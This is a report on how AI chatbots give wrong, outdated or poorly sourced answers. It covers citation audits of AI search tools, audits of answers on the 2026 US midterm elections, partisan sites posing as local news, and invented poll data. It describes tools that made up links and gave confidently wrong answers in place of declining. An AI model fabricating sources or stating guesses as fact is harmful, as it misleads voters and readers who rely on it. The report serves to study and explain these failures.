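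*Moffatt* is a Canadian tribunal's decision and doesn't bind courts in other countries. It also concerned a company's own chatbot describing that company's rules. If a general chatbot gives a traveler the wrong rule for an airline it has no connection with, the airline hasn't published anything false, and a claim against the chatbot's developer would raise different questions.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to inform users and to make AI-generated content identifiable. Customers can then learn that a machine wrote an answer, but not which sentences in it may be wrong.

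### News: the wrong article or the wrong time

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok-2 and a trial version of Grok-3. They gave each tool one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten per publisher, and asked it to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

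When the tools couldn't identify an article, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Some links led nowhere because the tools had made them up, and others led to syndicated or copied versions of the article. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee accurate citations.

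The test measured whether a tool could find the source of a text, whereas most readers already have an answer and need to know whether its source supports it. The systems tested are also well over a year old, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes that occur than of how often they occur now.

A system can make this kind of sourcing error without giving an outdated answer, and vice versa. A newspaper might report at 9 a.m. that a factory fire has injured four people, then update the number to eleven by 5 p.m. At 6 p.m., a reader might ask three chatbots about the fire.

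| The chatbot's answer | What it cites | Is the citation right? | Is the answer current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people injured | The newspaper's 9 a.m. report | Yes | No |
| Eleven people injured | An invented address on the newspaper's site | No | Yes |
| Four people injured | Another site's copy of the 9 a.m. report | Not the original | No |

The Tow Center's method would catch the second and third answers but not the first, because it covered where a text came from but not whether the facts had changed. A check on news therefore has to include the report's time and date, and a search for anything later. It is also worth finding the original article, because a newspaper that corrects or updates its own page may have no control over copies elsewhere, and a reader of a copy may see a recent date and never learn of the correction.

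The newspaper also has little control over how the chatbot uses its name. It can correct its article, but it can't withdraw an answer the chatbot has already given, and the person who read that answer may well blame the newspaper. Readers who want to report a mistake can't easily tell whether the newspaper or the chatbot made it, so they may not know where to complain.

Sometimes the article itself is unreliable. State-backed propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate news media and design their material to rank well in searches, according to Lawfare, a site about law and national security. They often do this mainly to get false claims into AI models' answers. Imitation of legitimate news also became a domestic problem in the 2026 American elections.

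### Wrong deadlines

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the largest audit of AI answers about the 2026 US midterms. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the audit from the firm Dewey Digital. By late October, the researchers had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. They took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

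In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, showing up on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three voting answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. For Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes a report by the public radio network NPR. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings.

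A voter who acts on a deadline that is a week too early loses nothing, but one who acts on a deadline that is a day too late may be unable to vote. An audit that counts each as one error gives them equal weight, so the 5.9% is more useful to voters than the 13.9%.

Other audits found error rates from zero to nearly half. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that error rates for ChatGPT and Google's AI fell to zero between two rounds of testing, but the answers were often incomplete and did not consistently direct voters to official state websites. *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* reports far more errors in a test on the Scottish election of May 2026.

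| Audit | Systems | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center, late 2025 | ChatGPT; Google AI | Factual error | 8.2%; 6.9% |
| States United Democracy Center, early 2026 | ChatGPT; Google AI | Verifiable factual error | 0%; 0% |
| *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation*, spring 2026 | Several, including ChatGPT and Grok | At least partly wrong | 44.4% on average |
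| Gardner, October 2026 | Seven systems | Outdated or inaccurate fact about voting | 13.9% |

The audits used different questions about different elections, so their results don't show that the systems improved and then got worse. States United also didn't test Claude or Copilot, which produced three quarters of the clear errors in the largest audit. Results also depend on what counts as an error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, a broader category than factual error. For example, an answer can give an accurate registration date but omit the state's earlier deadline for applications by mail, which a voter could then miss.

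The best check is to open the state election office's page and confirm that it covers the right election. That is harder for someone who reads Spanish more easily than English. In three states where Gardner's researchers also asked questions in Spanish, the systems refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time on voting questions, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. When Spanish answers cited an official source, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish. The other citations could be accurate and still not help that reader check the answer.

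### Real pages with hidden backers

An official page can settle a question about a deadline but usually not one about a candidate, so the reader has to judge who is making the claim. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how much seven chatbots helped with this. Its analysts published the results in *Politico* on September 25, 2026, and wrote that voters "are unknowingly being served partisan talking points" (quoted in Slashdot, *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026).

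Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes chatbot answers to prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that present themselves as local news. Of 168 answers, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site of this type, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, such a site was the only source named in the text, although other links sometimes followed.

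| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

The percentages are based on 24 answers per chatbot, so Claude and Gemini differ by only two answers. The 48.2% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary election questions lead to such sites, because the prompts already involved these sites. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the progressive networks had also published much more during that period. The most important finding for checking answers is that the label was almost always missing, and this finding depends less on the choice of questions.

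Two of the sites covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind The Alaska Navigator. A reader couldn't learn this from the names. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet unconnected to the similarly named Alaska Independent, had to report who was responsible.

NPR found another network in October. It asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, and about half of the responses cited sites that look like local news and promote Democratic candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories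 the Beacon had published were about McCann. Such a site may show that McCann has a plan, but it is a poor basis for comparing him with the other candidates.

Suppose a voter checks a statement about McCann's plan against the Beacon. The link works, and the relevant passage is easy to find and supports the statement. The date also counts in the site's favor, because a new propaganda site will always look more current than an old newspaper's archive. Someone registered The Alaska Independent's web address on May 30, 2026, so every article on that site was less than four months old when NewsGuard published its audit.

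Readers can detect the problem only by judging whether the source is reliable, and the page itself may not be enough for that. The Beacon describes itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. A voter who browsed the rest of the site might notice that every story was about one candidate, but finding out who paid for it would mean looking elsewhere, and even NPR couldn't identify the operators. Like the health overviews, the articles can mislead by omission without containing a false sentence, but here leaving out inconvenient facts serves a purpose.

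Reputable organizations can also repeat false data. On October 20, 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to inventing survey data. Its statement said it had "no history, formal credentials, or real data" behind most of its releases. By then *The New York Times* and other organizations that combine polls had picked up its numbers, which had also appeared in AI answers about 15 midterm races, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026). Before the admission, a voter who checked one of these answers thoroughly could have followed a citation to a respected site and found the exact figure with a recent date, even though the figure was invented.

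### Labels for unreliable sources

A source reliability label shows a website's rating beside the link, so that the reader doesn't have to investigate the publisher. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini for $4.95 a month, so it had a commercial interest in finding that chatbots don't warn people about partisan sites. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit, although it is fairly easy to verify whether an answer calls a site partisan.

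Labels address the step that failed with the Alaska sites, and they take almost no effort to read. But somebody has to rate a site first, and a group can register a new address faster than reviewers can investigate its owners. A campaign site that exists for only five months before an election might go unrated for much of that time. Users may also take a missing label to mean that nothing is wrong.

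A label also rates the publisher, not the particular claim, so a good rating for *The New York Times* would have made the invented polls look more solid. Conversely, a partisan site may accurately report a polling place or quote a candidate's speech. The reader still has to ask what kind of statement the source is supporting.

AI companies can filter out some of these sites before the reader sees an answer. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting the network of House campaign sites that ChatGPT cited. Yet Gemini cited partisan sites in 10 of its 24 answers in NewsGuard's test, so whatever kept out that network did not keep out the others. Filtering also lets the company decide which political sites count as news, and readers can't contest a decision they never see. With a label, readers can still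 see the source and disagree with its rating.

If neither citations nor date markers help a reader catch an error, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The chatbot's developer can point to a real source, the operators of that source's site may be anonymous, and an article that favors one candidate isn't necessarily false. Someone who misses a registration deadline can at least identify the wrong sentence in the chatbot's answer, but no compensation would restore the vote. Gardner says AI systems that "can't get simple facts straight" shouldn't provide them at all. Voters would then rely on the official website, which they already needed to check the chatbot's answers.
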